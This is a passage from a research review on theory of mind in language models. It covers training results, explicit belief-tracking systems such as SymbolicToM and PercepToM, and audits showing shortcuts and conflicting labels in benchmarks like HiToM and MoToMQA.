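| 7B, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

Even the smallest model scored higher than GPT-4o's 46.2% on the fourth-order questions. The 0.5B model's written reasoning did not contribute to this result. In one example, it copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then answered correctly. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on HiToM rose from 41% to 79%.

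The long-context 7B model did write about who had seen what. To test whether this reasoning was useful, Lu and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o mini, whose fourth-order accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. When they removed the reasoning's concluding sentence, accuracy was still 77.3%. That figure may overstate how much the rest of the reasoning helps, because it sometimes gives the answer before the last sentence.

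As a side effect, fine-tuning reduced scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, almost to zero, whereas reinforcement learning barely changed them.

### How far the gains carry

Trained models can score higher on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones, even though fourth-order questions should be harder. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on HiToM's first three orders. The model's accuracy then rose with each order, from 73% on first-order questions to 94% on fourth-order ones.

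Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, explain why. In HiToM, the answer is nearly always where the object was when the outermost person in the question left the room, whatever the others saw. Using this rule alone scores 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. They searched eight benchmarks for such shortcuts and found them in four: HiToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM. All of Lu and colleagues' theory-of-mind tests came from these four, so the high scores on those tests are weak evidence of belief tracking.

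Sarangi and Salam also trained the model on every combination of HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories that they kept out of training, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model using chain-of-thought. The gains also barely carried over to a new question format. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on its two-choice questions from 27% to 91.5%, but no version of the model scored above 45.9% on its list questions, where the untrained model scored 43%.

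Zhong and colleagues then compared training on ExploreToM with training on OpenToM, in which they had found no shortcuts. These are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 95.8 | 94.3 |
| ExploreToM | HiToM | 43.6 | 34.2 | 35.3 |
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
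| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

ExploreToM's stories are hard for untrained models but not necessarily good training material. Lu and colleagues' mixed training set also produced skills that depended on wording. Their fine-tuned 7B model scored 96% on ExploreToM's bare event lists but 78% on versions rewritten as natural prose. The drop on HiToM in the table is harder to interpret, because a model could lose points there just by learning a different shortcut.

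Reinforcement learning on OpenToM improved the model's score by 43 points on that benchmark, but by only 3 on ToMATO and 9 on ExploreToM. Transfer within OpenToM was stronger. Training on first-order questions alone raised second-order accuracy from 46% to 74%, compared with 65% for fine-tuning. Written reasoning also helped on OpenToM, where reinforcement learning without it reached only 78.7%.

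The same experiment compares training against scaffolds on one backbone. On OpenToM, SimToM scored 49.7%, AutoToM, which automates inverse planning, scored 56.9%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 89.1%. But only the reinforcement-learning model was trained on OpenToM questions, so its small gains on ToMATO and ExploreToM are a better guide to what training offers on unfamiliar material.

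### Training a model to state its beliefs

Training and explicit tracking can also work together. *EpiAgent* (2026) trains a model to write down a belief about its opponent and then act on it in two games. The backbone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, plays both sides. In the first game, a buyer and a seller, each with a hidden persona (patient, balanced or urgent), negotiate a price. The second is a five-round version of Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, with four personas such as a habitual bluffer.

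On each turn, the model guesses the opponent's persona and then chooses an action. Training alternates between the two steps. The action step earns the game's reward, plus a bonus for varied play. The belief step earns more when the guess makes the opponent's next move more predictable:

reward = log p(next observation | history, own action, own private information, guessed persona)

If the model guesses "urgent" and the seller then makes a large concession, the guess earns a high reward. This applies the logic of inverse planning without labels for the true personas, and the model itself estimates the probability.

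The main comparison is with an agent that had the same backbone and number of training rounds but no belief step. Across five types of opponent, counting only games without illegal moves, *EpiAgent* averaged 0.092 as the buyer in bargaining, while the agent without a belief step averaged 0.041. A bargaining score of 0 means no deal or a deal at the player's worst acceptable price, and 1 means a deal at the target price. In poker, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, *EpiAgent* averaged 0.042 and the other agent averaged −0.026. Training only the action step lowered the average reward in both games.

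To check whether the guesses affected play, the researchers replaced them with random personas or the true ones, without retraining the model:

| Persona supplied | Bargaining, buyer | Bargaining, seller | Poker, second player | Poker, first player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| Model's own guess | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True persona | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

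In three of the four roles, the model's own guesses at the persona gave over 70% of the improvement that the true persona gave over a random one. For the seller, they gave only about a quarter of that improvement, a gain small enough to be noise.

The opponents in these tests used different prompting and training methods, but all had the same backbone as *EpiAgent* and played the same two games. A copy of itself may be easier for a model to predict than a person or an unrelated model. The beliefs are also first-order and concern a persona that stays fixed throughout the game, so the training never requires the model to detect that someone has missed a change.

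## Turning a story into a record of who believes what

An explicit tracker needs two rules to detect that someone has missed a change. One determines which part of the world a person can access at each moment, and the other lets only that part change the person's beliefs. A log of events is not enough because, as *Who Knows What* (2026) points out, tracking what happened does not establish what information each person had.

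### Observation and update

Qian and colleagues write both rules as functions. The observation function Ω takes the state of the world E at step t and returns the part that person u can access:

O(u, t) = Ω(E(t), u)

The update rule Γ combines this observation with the person's previous belief:

B(u, t) = Γ(B(u, t − 1), O(u, t))

For a single fact, such as the key's location, Γ covers three cases:

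- If u sees the key go somewhere new, that location replaces the old belief.
- If u hears a message about the key, the message replaces the old belief. People who don't hear it keep theirs.
- If neither happens, the old belief stands. Perspective leakage breaks this rule.

The state of the world does not appear in the second formula, so the key's real location can reach Ben's belief only through something he observes. Here are the rules applied to the story about Ana and Ben, with a phone call added at the end:

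| Event | World | Ben observes | Ben believes | Ana believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana puts the key in the drawer | Drawer | Key goes into drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 2. Ben leaves | Drawer | Nothing new about the key | Drawer | Drawer |
| 3, version A. Ana moves the key, unseen by Ben | Box | Nothing | Drawer | Box |
| 3, version B. Ana moves the key while Ben watches | Box | Key goes into box | Box | Box |
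| 4. Ana phones Ben and says the key is in the box | Box | The message | Box | Box |

The observation function is harder to specify than the update rule. Liu and colleagues use the standard notation for partly observable worlds, in which the probability of an observation depends on the state of the world and on what the person does to observe it. In version B, Ben sees the move only because he looks through the window. If the story doesn't say whether he looked, a tracker can guess or assign a probability.

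Messages also need a more careful rule than the second one, because people don't believe everything they hear. Suppose that in version B Ana phones Ben and says the key is still in the drawer. Ben saw her move it, but a tracker that copies every message into the hearer's beliefs would record that he believes the lie. One solution is to record what a person saw separately from what they heard. The planning language in Yi and colleagues' system does this, and the language model then infers what the person concludes.

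Finally, replacing a belief erases the old one unless the record has dates. Nguyen and colleagues recorded both speakers' beliefs at each turn when they built their test of changed beliefs.

### Belief graphs in SymbolicToM

SymbolicToM, which Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, introduced, was an early system of this kind for language models. It stores the world as a graph whose nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and whose links are relations such as "is in". Each person's beliefs have a graph of their own, and so does each person's view of another's beliefs. When the program reaches the sentence "Ana moves the key to the box", it takes four steps:

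1. A classifier finds the links that the sentence contradicts, in this case the one between the key and the drawer.
2. A language model states the result of the action ("The key is in the box"), and a parser turns this into a new link.
3. The program looks for witnesses. Anyone connected to the new link, directly or through other links, counts as one. Ana is in the same room as the box, so she is a witness. Ben has left, so he is not.
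4. The program adds the new link to the witnesses' graphs and deletes the contradicted one.

To answer "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the key is?", the program selects the graph for Ana's view of Ben and retrieves the story sentences its links are based on. It then gives the language model those sentences with the question "Where is the key?", so the model no longer has to reason about anyone's beliefs.

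The number of graphs is the number of people raised to the power of the highest order. With five people, second-order questions take 25 graphs and fourth-order questions take 625, although the program can skip any that a question doesn't require.

The program updates a nested graph only if everyone in it witnessed the event. This works when the witnesses can see each other, but in version B, Ana doesn't know that Ben is watching. The table shows where the key is in each graph after the move, depending on whom the program lists as witnesses.

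| Graph | Only Ana listed | Ana and Ben listed | Correct for version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's belief | Box | Box | Box |
| Ben's belief | Drawer | Box | Box |
| Ana's view of Ben's belief | Drawer | Box | Drawer |
| Ben's view of Ana's belief | Drawer | Box | Box |

The first column of answers is correct for version A, but neither list of witnesses gives the right answers for version B. The graphs could hold those answers, but the rule for filling the graphs cannot produce them. Nested beliefs depend on who saw whom watching, as Qian and colleagues note, and a single list of witnesses per event does not record that.

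The witness rule has other gaps. Ben would not count as a witness at the window, because he is outside the room. If he came back in version A, the program would record him as knowing everything linked to the room, including the contents of the closed box. Sclar and colleagues point out that, under this rule, someone "in the USA" would witness everything that happens there.

Even in simple stories, it can be unclear who saw what. In one ToMi template, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object to a container. Sclar and colleagues asked 20 people where Ethan thinks the object is. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% gave the benchmark's answer, the original location. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because pantries are usually in or near kitchens. The researchers therefore added sentences to specify which room each container was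 in.

On the clarified stories, SymbolicToM raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 94% on first-order false beliefs and from 64% to 89% on second-order ones. GPT-4 with SymbolicToM answered every question correctly on three sets of longer stories built from the same kinds of event, while a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on ToMi fell from 98.5% on the original stories to between 32% and 68% on the longer ones. Rewording the sentences reduced SymbolicToM's accuracy, because the classifier and parser made more mistakes.

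These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since current models solve such stories unaided. They also depend more on the program than on the models. When Jung and colleagues ran SymbolicToM with five models in 2024, all five scored 97.7% on false beliefs, which suggests that the remaining errors came from its graphs.

### Separating perception from belief in PercepToM

Jung and colleagues wanted to avoid rules written for one benchmark, so in PercepToM the language model lists the witnesses. They distinguish perception inference, which is judging who saw or heard each event, from perception-to-belief inference, which is working out what each person then believes. In version A, the first gives "Ben did not see the move" and the second gives "Ben thinks the key is in the drawer".

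To test the abilities separately, the researchers labelled every sentence in a sample of ToMi stories with the characters who perceived what it described. They started from SymbolicToM's output, which needed correcting. For example, it treated Olivia's private liking for a skirt as something everyone in the room had perceived.

The table gives accuracy (%) on ToMi's false-belief questions. In the second column of scores, the model is given the whole story with the correct perceivers marked. In the last two columns, a program first removes everything that the person the question is about did not perceive, using either the model's own list of perceivers or the correct one.

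| Model | Story only | Whole story, correct list | Filtered by model's list | Filtered by correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 86.3 | 91.5 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7 | 38.4 | 93.7 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3 | 32.0 | 74.4 | 98.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 97.0 |

Marking the perceivers helped little and sometimes hurt, while filtering by the same correct information brought every model to at least 97%. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' weak ability to ignore irrelevant information, known as inhibitory control.

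On true-belief questions, where the person has seen everything relevant, four of the five models did better with the marked story than with the filtered one. GPT-4o scored 85% with the marked story and 66% with the filtered one. SymbolicToM scored close to 100% on these questions, and Jung and colleagues suspect this is because it reworded "Where will Bob look for the celery?" as "Where is the celery?" If so, some of SymbolicToM's advantage came from asking an easier question.

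A correct list of perceivers also didn't ensure consistent answers about what the speakers in FANToM's conversations knew, at least for the 2024 models tested. When the text was filtered using the correct list, GPT-4o passed 57% of the false-belief question sets under the strict score, GPT-4 Turbo passed 34%, and the other three models passed between 4% and 16%.

### Can models write the record themselves?

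Later systems often have a language model write the whole record. The version of SymbolicToM in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, for instance, uses two prompts. With the first, the model writes a line of text for each update, giving the time, the person, the belief and the evidence for it. With the second, the model answers from those lines. How well this works compared with other prompts varies by model.

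Bawatneh and colleagues evaluated the record itself. In the first stage of OmniToM, a model reads a story and lists the relevant facts about the world and each person's beliefs. The reference lists for the 895 stories contain 22,343 such statements. In the second stage, the model receives the reference list and gives every statement seven labels:

| Label | What it records | Always choosing the commonest value (%) | Best model (%) |
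|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Number of nested beliefs | 55.8 | 97.3 |
| Truth status | True, false or unknown | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| Knowledge access | Private, shared by some or known to all | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| Representation | Stated or implied | 55.7 | 89.0 |
| Content type | Location, emotion, intention and so on | 34.7 | 86.4 |
| Mental source | Seen, remembered, told, inferred and so on | 33.6 | 86.7 |
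| Context | Deceptive, outdated, hypothetical or none of these | 91.5 | 93.0 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall labelling accuracy, at 85.95%. Always choosing the most common value would score about 57%. In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, at 61.63%. The two scores use different measures, and labelling is easier because the model does not have to find the beliefs itself.

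Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was 78.5% for facts about the world, 52.9% for first-order beliefs and 54.9% for more deeply nested ones. Its score fell when it had to attribute a belief to someone, but did not fall further with more nesting. It mainly erred by leaving statements out, writing 12,681, just over half as many as the reference contains. About 80% of those matched the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly erred by adding statements that were not in the reference, which was true of 45% of the 24,258 it wrote.

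Labelling shows a similar weakness. Of the seven categories, knowledge access, which records who has a piece of information, had the lowest best score. Mistral Small labelled 91% of private beliefs correctly but only 10% of shared ones. The label itself may be part of the problem, since three human annotators agreed unanimously on 86% of knowledge access labels, the lowest rate for any category.

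The scores depend heavily on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged whether a model's statements matched them. Bawatneh and colleagues chose both models by comparing their output with human work on 21 separate stories, but nobody audited the finished benchmark. On those 21 stories, Claude's lists scored only 72.9% against lists that human experts had agreed on. A careful person's list would probably also score well below 100% against Claude's, so 61.63% may be less poor than it looks.

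The choice of judge matters even more. GPT-5 agreed with people on 87.8% of matches, and Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 75.9%. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama as the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. Keeping GPT-5 but using reference lists written by Mistral Large raised scores by 2 to 7 points and put Gemma 3 27B ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order of the models changed only slightly in either test, but the exact scores mean little on their own.

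Part of the drop from facts to beliefs may also come from the scoring. Facts about the world nearly repeat the story's sentences, but a scene can support many reasonable lists of implied beliefs, and a model loses points for listing different beliefs than Claude did. The labelling stage avoids this problem because every model receives the same statements. Accuracy there was also lowest for first-order beliefs, at 72% overall and 59% for knowledge access. This supports the conclusion that models have trouble tracking who knows what, though Claude produced these labels too.

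Models wrote better records for some kinds of story than for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was 71.6% on classic false-belief stories, but about 55% on ambiguous stories and stories in which a character hints at something. Trackers tested mainly on stories about moved objects have therefore had relatively easy tests. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so current ones may do better. More reasoning is unlikely to solve the problem completely, since turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode did not improve its records on the 21 validation stories.

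A model can record characters' beliefs well but answer questions about the story poorly, or the reverse. Gemma 3 27B ranked second of nine models at writing down beliefs but last at answering multiple-choice questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what had happened.

### What a mistake in the record costs

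These hidden errors are a good reason to keep a record, because a correct answer alone would not have revealed them. But once a system answers from its record, a mistake in the record affects every answer that depends on it. Suppose a tracker misses the sentence "Ben leaves" in version A. It then treats him as present for the move and records his belief as "box". It will wrongly predict that he opens the box, that Ana expects him to, and that he doesn't need to be told about the move. Each conclusion follows from the record, so checking the reasoning will not expose the mistake. But a person can find the missing line by comparing the record with the story, and adding it corrects all three answers. With end-to-end prompting, the model rereads the story for each question, so one misreading need not affect the next answer, but it can't be corrected in a single place.

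In PercepToM's results, Llama 3 70B scored 74.4% when the program filtered stories by the model's own list of perceivers and 98.0% when it used the correct list, so mistakes in the list lowered its score by about 24 points. For the same reason, GPT-4o lost 8 points on ToMi but less than one on FANToM's false-belief conversations, where it identified the listeners correctly for 97.7% of utterances. These conversations have about 23 utterances each, so if errors were independent, 42% of GPT-4o's lists would contain at least one. Most of those errors evidently did not affect the answers.

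Whether an error in the record matters depends on the question. In an example from Jung and colleagues, Lucas leaves a cellar while Ella is there, but the model lists only Lucas as having perceived his exit. Ella then moves some boots. The omission doesn't matter if we ask where Lucas will look for them, but it does if we ask where Ella thinks he will look, because that depends on her knowing he left.

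A poor record can be worse than none. Yi and colleagues tested Discrete World Models, an earlier method that has the language model describe how the situation changes. On belief questions in MMToM-QA, GPT-4o scored 85.3% with step-by-step prompting and 46.0% with this method. But on MuMa-ToM's belief questions, the method raised GPT-4o's score from 57.8% to 76.7%.

Checking the record with code catches some mistakes but can introduce others. Of the 40 errors that Yi and colleagues inspected in their own system, 13 came from a wrong or incomplete record. In one case, David walks to a kitchen cabinet, opens and closes it, and starts to open another. The language model had classified the first cabinet as a place instead of a container, so the program rejected the opening action without a warning and recorded nothing after David's walk. The model then had to use a record in which David had not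 seen inside any cabinet to infer what he was looking for. The mistake was easy to find in the record, despite the missing warning.

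## How nested belief questions are built and scored

Most claims that a system can track nested beliefs rest on its scores on a few benchmarks. For nearly all of these benchmarks, a program generates the stories, selects whose beliefs to nest and computes each official answer, or label. A shortcut or mistake in that program affects the scores of every system tested on the benchmark.

### Four benchmarks

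| Benchmark | Stories | Highest published order | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (2019) | Generated, about 9 lines | 2 | Name of a place |
| HiToM (2023) | Generated, about 26 lines | 4 | One of 15 containers |
| ExploreToM (2024) | Generated to defeat a chosen model | 2 | Yes or no, or the name of an object or place |
| MoToMQA (2024) | Seven, written by hand, about 200 words | 6, counting the reader | True or false |

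A program generates ToMi's stories by moving people between rooms and objects between containers. According to Sclar and colleagues' paper on SymbolicToM, the questions ask where an object is, where it was earlier, where one person believes it is, and where one person thinks another believes it is. The stories average only two containers, so a guess between them is right about half the time.

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), also written HiToM or Hi-ToM, extended this design to fourth-order questions. Its stories have one to three chapters. In each chapter, five people enter a room, and each in turn either moves an object or leaves it where it is, then exits. In half the stories, people also make deceptive claims about where objects are, either publicly or to one other person. A listener believes a claim only if the speaker left the room after the listener did. The model receives this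 rule and several others with each story, so the benchmark also tests whether the model can apply unfamiliar rules.

HiToM's first-order question asks where one person thinks the object is, its second-order question asks where someone else thinks that person thinks it is, and so on. He and colleagues also reported joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also got every lower-order question about the same story right. They found that GPT-4 often gave the same answer at every order. Its fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer 59.8% of the time, whereas the correct answers to those two questions were the same 22.2% of the time.

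*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator with a larger set of actions. Characters can talk privately or publicly, change an object (by salting an apple, for example), get distracted, or watch in secret as Ben does in version B. For each action, hand-written code updates the world, each character's beliefs and their beliefs about one another. This code also produces the labels. A language model only supplies the setting and can turn the list of events into prose.

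To find stories that a chosen model gets wrong, the generator extends partial stories by a few actions at a time, asks the model questions about them and gives priority to those with the lowest value of

f = g + h

Here g is the model's accuracy on the story's questions. The second term, h, is larger when fewer of the sampled continuations meet the researchers' requirements, such as having a certain number of characters.

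The scores of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B mentioned earlier are each model's worst result across 18 sets of allowed actions. On their easiest sets, the two models scored 77% and 75%. All of the questions were first-order, so a story can be very hard for a model even when the questions involve no nesting.

### The claim of adult-level performance

The best-known early claim about higher-order theory of mind comes from MoToMQA, a benchmark introduced in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024). It has seven stories about social situations, each with 20 statements to judge true or false. Half the statements concern mental states, and the other half are factual statements of similar complexity. For comparison, 29,259 people in the UK each judged one statement. GPT-4 scored 89% on the mental-state statements, and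 people scored 90%. On the sixth-order statements, GPT-4 scored 93% and people scored 82%.

The sixth-order lead was not statistically significant, but people's lead at fifth order (98% to 82%) was. Each order had only 14 statements, each tested under four conditions, so the difference at sixth order is six of 56 results. For the human score, Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct if most of the people who saw it judged it correctly. A majority is usually more accurate than its individual members, so the human score is probably higher than a typical person's accuracy.

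They also counted the reader's own mental state as the first order. In this report, only the people named in the question count toward the order, so their sixth order is at most fifth order here.

### Effective order

Even a correct count of the names can overstate how much reasoning a question requires. If four people together watch a key being put in a drawer and nothing else happens, a fourth-order question about where the key is has the same answer as a first-order one. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the events needed to answer a question.

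Take a question that names k people, starting with the outermost. In "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the key is?", k is 2. The question contains a series of shorter ones, called prefixes. The first prefix concerns Ana's own belief, and the second concerns what she thinks Ben believes. For each prefix j, we find s(j), the latest event that settles it. For one person, this is the last event that set their own belief. For a longer chain, it is the last event that the first person observed and that, as far as they know, the second person observed too, and so on down the chain. The effective order, r, is the number of different events in this list:

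r = |{s(1), s(2), …, s(k)}| ≤ k

A question has full effective order if r = k, meaning that each layer of belief depends on a different event. The table applies this to version A, where Ben misses the move to the box.

| Question in version A | Event that settles the first belief | Event that settles the nested belief | Effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Ana think Ben thinks the key is? | Ana moves the key to the box | Ana puts the key in the drawer | 2 |
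| Where does Ben think Ana thinks the key is? | Ana puts the key in the drawer | Ana puts the key in the drawer | 1 |

We can answer the second question by working out only Ben's belief. This still requires some theory of mind, because a model that gives the key's real location gets the question wrong. But a correct answer to a question with a low effective order is weak evidence of nested reasoning.

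Full effective order doesn't rule out shortcuts either. In version A, a model that works out only Ben's belief gets the first question right. In version B, the same two events determine the answer to that question and its effective order is still 2, but the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A good test of nested beliefs needs full effective order and an answer that no simpler question shares.

### The audit

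You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the highest-order questions in three benchmarks, using the event logs that the stories were generated from.

| Benchmark | Order | Questions audited | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| HiToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions depend on four separate events, and 89 depend on one or two. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question that keeps only the first agents in the chain. The share of questions that depend on as many separate events as their order falls from 40% at second order to 9.2% at third and 2.5% at fourth.

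Layers of belief collapse into one another in three ways. In 54% of collapsed layers in HiToM, an added person relies on the same event as the person before them, as in the question about what Ben thinks Ana thinks. In another 33%, people saw different events but nothing relevant changed in between, as would happen if Ben left and Ana only watered the plants. In the remaining 13%, a single claim or statement, such as "Ana is sure Ben thinks the key is in the drawer", settles several beliefs at once.

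The second pattern accounts for nearly all the collapsed questions in ExploreToM. Its generator can identify "interesting" questions, whose answers would change if they were about someone else, but these can still have a low effective order. Suppose a third person, Cleo, watches Ana move the key in version A. Cleo thinks Ana believes it is in the box, while Ben thinks Ana believes it is in the drawer. The question about Ben and Ana is then interesting, but a single event still determines its answer. The ExploreToM figure covers only questions about location, which make up about a third of the second-order questions in the released sample.

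MoToMQA has no event logs, so You and colleagues used a language model to identify the relevant events. Street and colleagues had counted every mental-state verb, including verbs joined by "and", which don't add nesting. Their fifth- and sixth-order statements contain only three or four nested layers, and the sixth-order ones have an average effective order of 2. In ten of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story states the nested mental state directly. GPT-4's 93% is therefore not evidence that it could keep four perspectives apart, let alone six.

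The audit depends on correctly encoding who observed what. To check their encodings, You and colleagues used them to compute answers, then compared those answers with the benchmarks' labels. The answers matched the labels on 98.5% of the ExploreToM questions, but on only about 77% of the ToMi questions. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in ToMi's labels, which others had already reported. If some of the errors were in the encodings instead, the audit would be less reliable for ToMi.

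### Conflicting labels in HiToM

HiToM has 600 different questions, 120 at each order from zero to four. Each appears twice in the released data, once with a prompt asking for a direct answer and once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The two copies should have the same label, but You et al. found 138 pairs whose labels differ.

A system that gives both copies the same answer can match only one of two conflicting labels. Its highest possible score on all 1,200 rows is therefore 1,062, or 88.5%. The same calculation for each order gives these ceilings:

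| Order | Questions with conflicting labels (of 120) | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 35 | 85.4% |
| 3 | 48 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 55 | 77.1% |
| All | 138 | 88.5% |

The cause is unclear. The rules about whom to believe are a plausible cause, but they can explain at most 45 of the 55 fourth-order conflicts, because only 45 questions at that order involve claims.

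The ceiling probably explains most of UserHarness's errors on HiToM. Qian and colleagues tested it on 1,200 examples, 240 at each order, which means they included both copies. It scored between 86.25% and 87.08% with 11 backbones, and the rules-only version scored 86.42%, so each version made 155 to 165 errors. The researchers minimised randomness in the system's output, so it probably gave both copies the same answer. If it did, conflicting labels made 138 of those errors unavoidable. Qian and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the difficulty of deeper nesting. But label conflicts also become more common at higher orders, and they explain why a model with 8 billion parameters scored almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

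Results of 100% need a different explanation. *Mind the Perspective* reports that its method, RecToM, answered every question correctly with two of its four backbones. It used 400 questions, 80 at each order, but does not explain how they were selected. Only 65 fourth-order questions have matching labels, so any 80 different ones include at least 15 with conflicting labels. If the rows had been drawn at random from both copies, a perfect reasoner would be expected to score only about 77% at fourth order.

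Their selection must therefore have favoured rows whose labels agreed with RecToM's answers. The reason may be innocent: they may have used only one of the two prompt formats, and that format may happen to have the correct labels. Either way, RecToM's 100% and UserHarness's 87% come from different tests, so the 13-point gap is not evidence that one method is better.

HopTrace, the method from You et al., scored between 81.9% and 87.6% on HiToM's released labels. They do not say whether they scored one copy of each question or both, so the 88.5% ceiling may not apply.

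The conflicts also affect comparisons between prompts. He et al. found that step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 1.8 points, from 58.1% to 59.9%. If they used the labels that were later released, they scored the two prompts against partly different answers, and such a small difference is weak evidence about which prompt works better.

### HopToM

To address these problems, You and colleagues built a benchmark, HopToM. They first decided who would observe each event and who would know about it, then chose the questions, and wrote the stories last. This order let them check that every layer of a question depended on a different event.

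The question set uses ten belief structures, built around situations such as secret observation, deception, and learning only later what someone else had known. Each structure has ten variants with different names, settings and objects, and each variant appears as both a story and a dialogue. Every text has five certified questions, one at each order from one to five, all with full effective order. It also has four control questions, at orders two to five, in which layers collapse or a simpler belief gives the correct answer. The full set contains 1,000 certified questions and 800 controls.

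The table shows accuracy (%) by order. The model scores are for direct questions with free-text answers.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, certified | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, certified | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Average of four models, certified | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People, certified | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
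| People, controls | – | 76.7 | 55.0 | 41.7 | 11.7 |

The other two models were Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Average accuracy dropped from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth, but it did not fall steadily. Each score covers 200 questions, but these come from only ten belief structures, so one hard or easy structure can shift the score considerably. You et al. suggest that the slight rise at fifth order came from the way they built the questions. The deepest belief usually depends on one of the first events in the story, so a model that gives an early location will sometimes be right.

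These scores also understate what the models can do, because You et al. did not ask for extended thinking in the main runs. When they turned it on, average accuracy on direct questions rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth order.

The answer format made an even bigger difference for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 35.2% on the certified story questions with free-text answers and 89.2% when it could choose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell slightly. You and colleagues point out that options provide clues and let a model rule out wrong answers. But the wrong options could include the most tempting mistakes, which are the real state of affairs and the answers to shorter prefixes. Elimination alone seems unlikely to account for a gain of 54 points, so Claude's low free-text score may partly reflect how it responds to that format. For example,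 it may have reasoned more before answering when it saw a list of options.

### Answers that stop at a shallower belief

You et al. examined the wrong answers of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On certified fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter prefix of the question. This is like answering a question about what Ana thinks Ben thinks with what Ana thinks.

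The percentages alone are hard to interpret. A fourth-order question has three shorter prefixes, and a story may mention only five or six possible answers, so a random guess would also match the answer to one of those prefixes fairly often.

The interventions provide stronger evidence. The researchers blocked attention from the question and answer to one story paragraph at a time and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. When the model was right, blocking attention to the paragraph that settled the full question had the largest effect, reducing the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats for Gemma and 12.1 for Qwen. A drop of 12 nats makes an answer about 160,000 times less likely. Blocking attention to a paragraph that settled one of the shorter prefixes had an effect of 0.5 nats or less.

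When a wrong answer matched a shorter prefix, this pattern reversed. Hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter prefix had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, while hiding the paragraph with the correct evidence changed almost nothing. The models had therefore answered from real evidence about a simpler question than the one they were asked, rather than guessing at random.

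Both models did much better when a simpler question had the same answer. On certified questions above first order, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen 56% when this shortcut worked, and both scored 10% when it did not. Neither model used extended thinking, so it is unclear whether reasoning models make the same kind of mistake.

### What a test that people fail can measure

The human results come from 20 people recruited through a Chinese online survey panel, who each read three stories and answered 27 questions. They could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the full text. Four of the participants' 60 fourth-order answers were correct (6.7%). This score reflects memory as well as reasoning, so it doesn't show how well people would do with the text in front of them.

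Nesting alone can't explain the low human scores. In the study by Anaki and colleagues described earlier, women averaged 96% on second-order stories built like versions A and B, but people who took HopToM's test got only 31.7% of its certified second-order questions right. Both tests nest two people's beliefs, but HopToM's stories contain many more events to remember. A low score on HopToM is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks theory of mind, since people have that ability and scored even lower.

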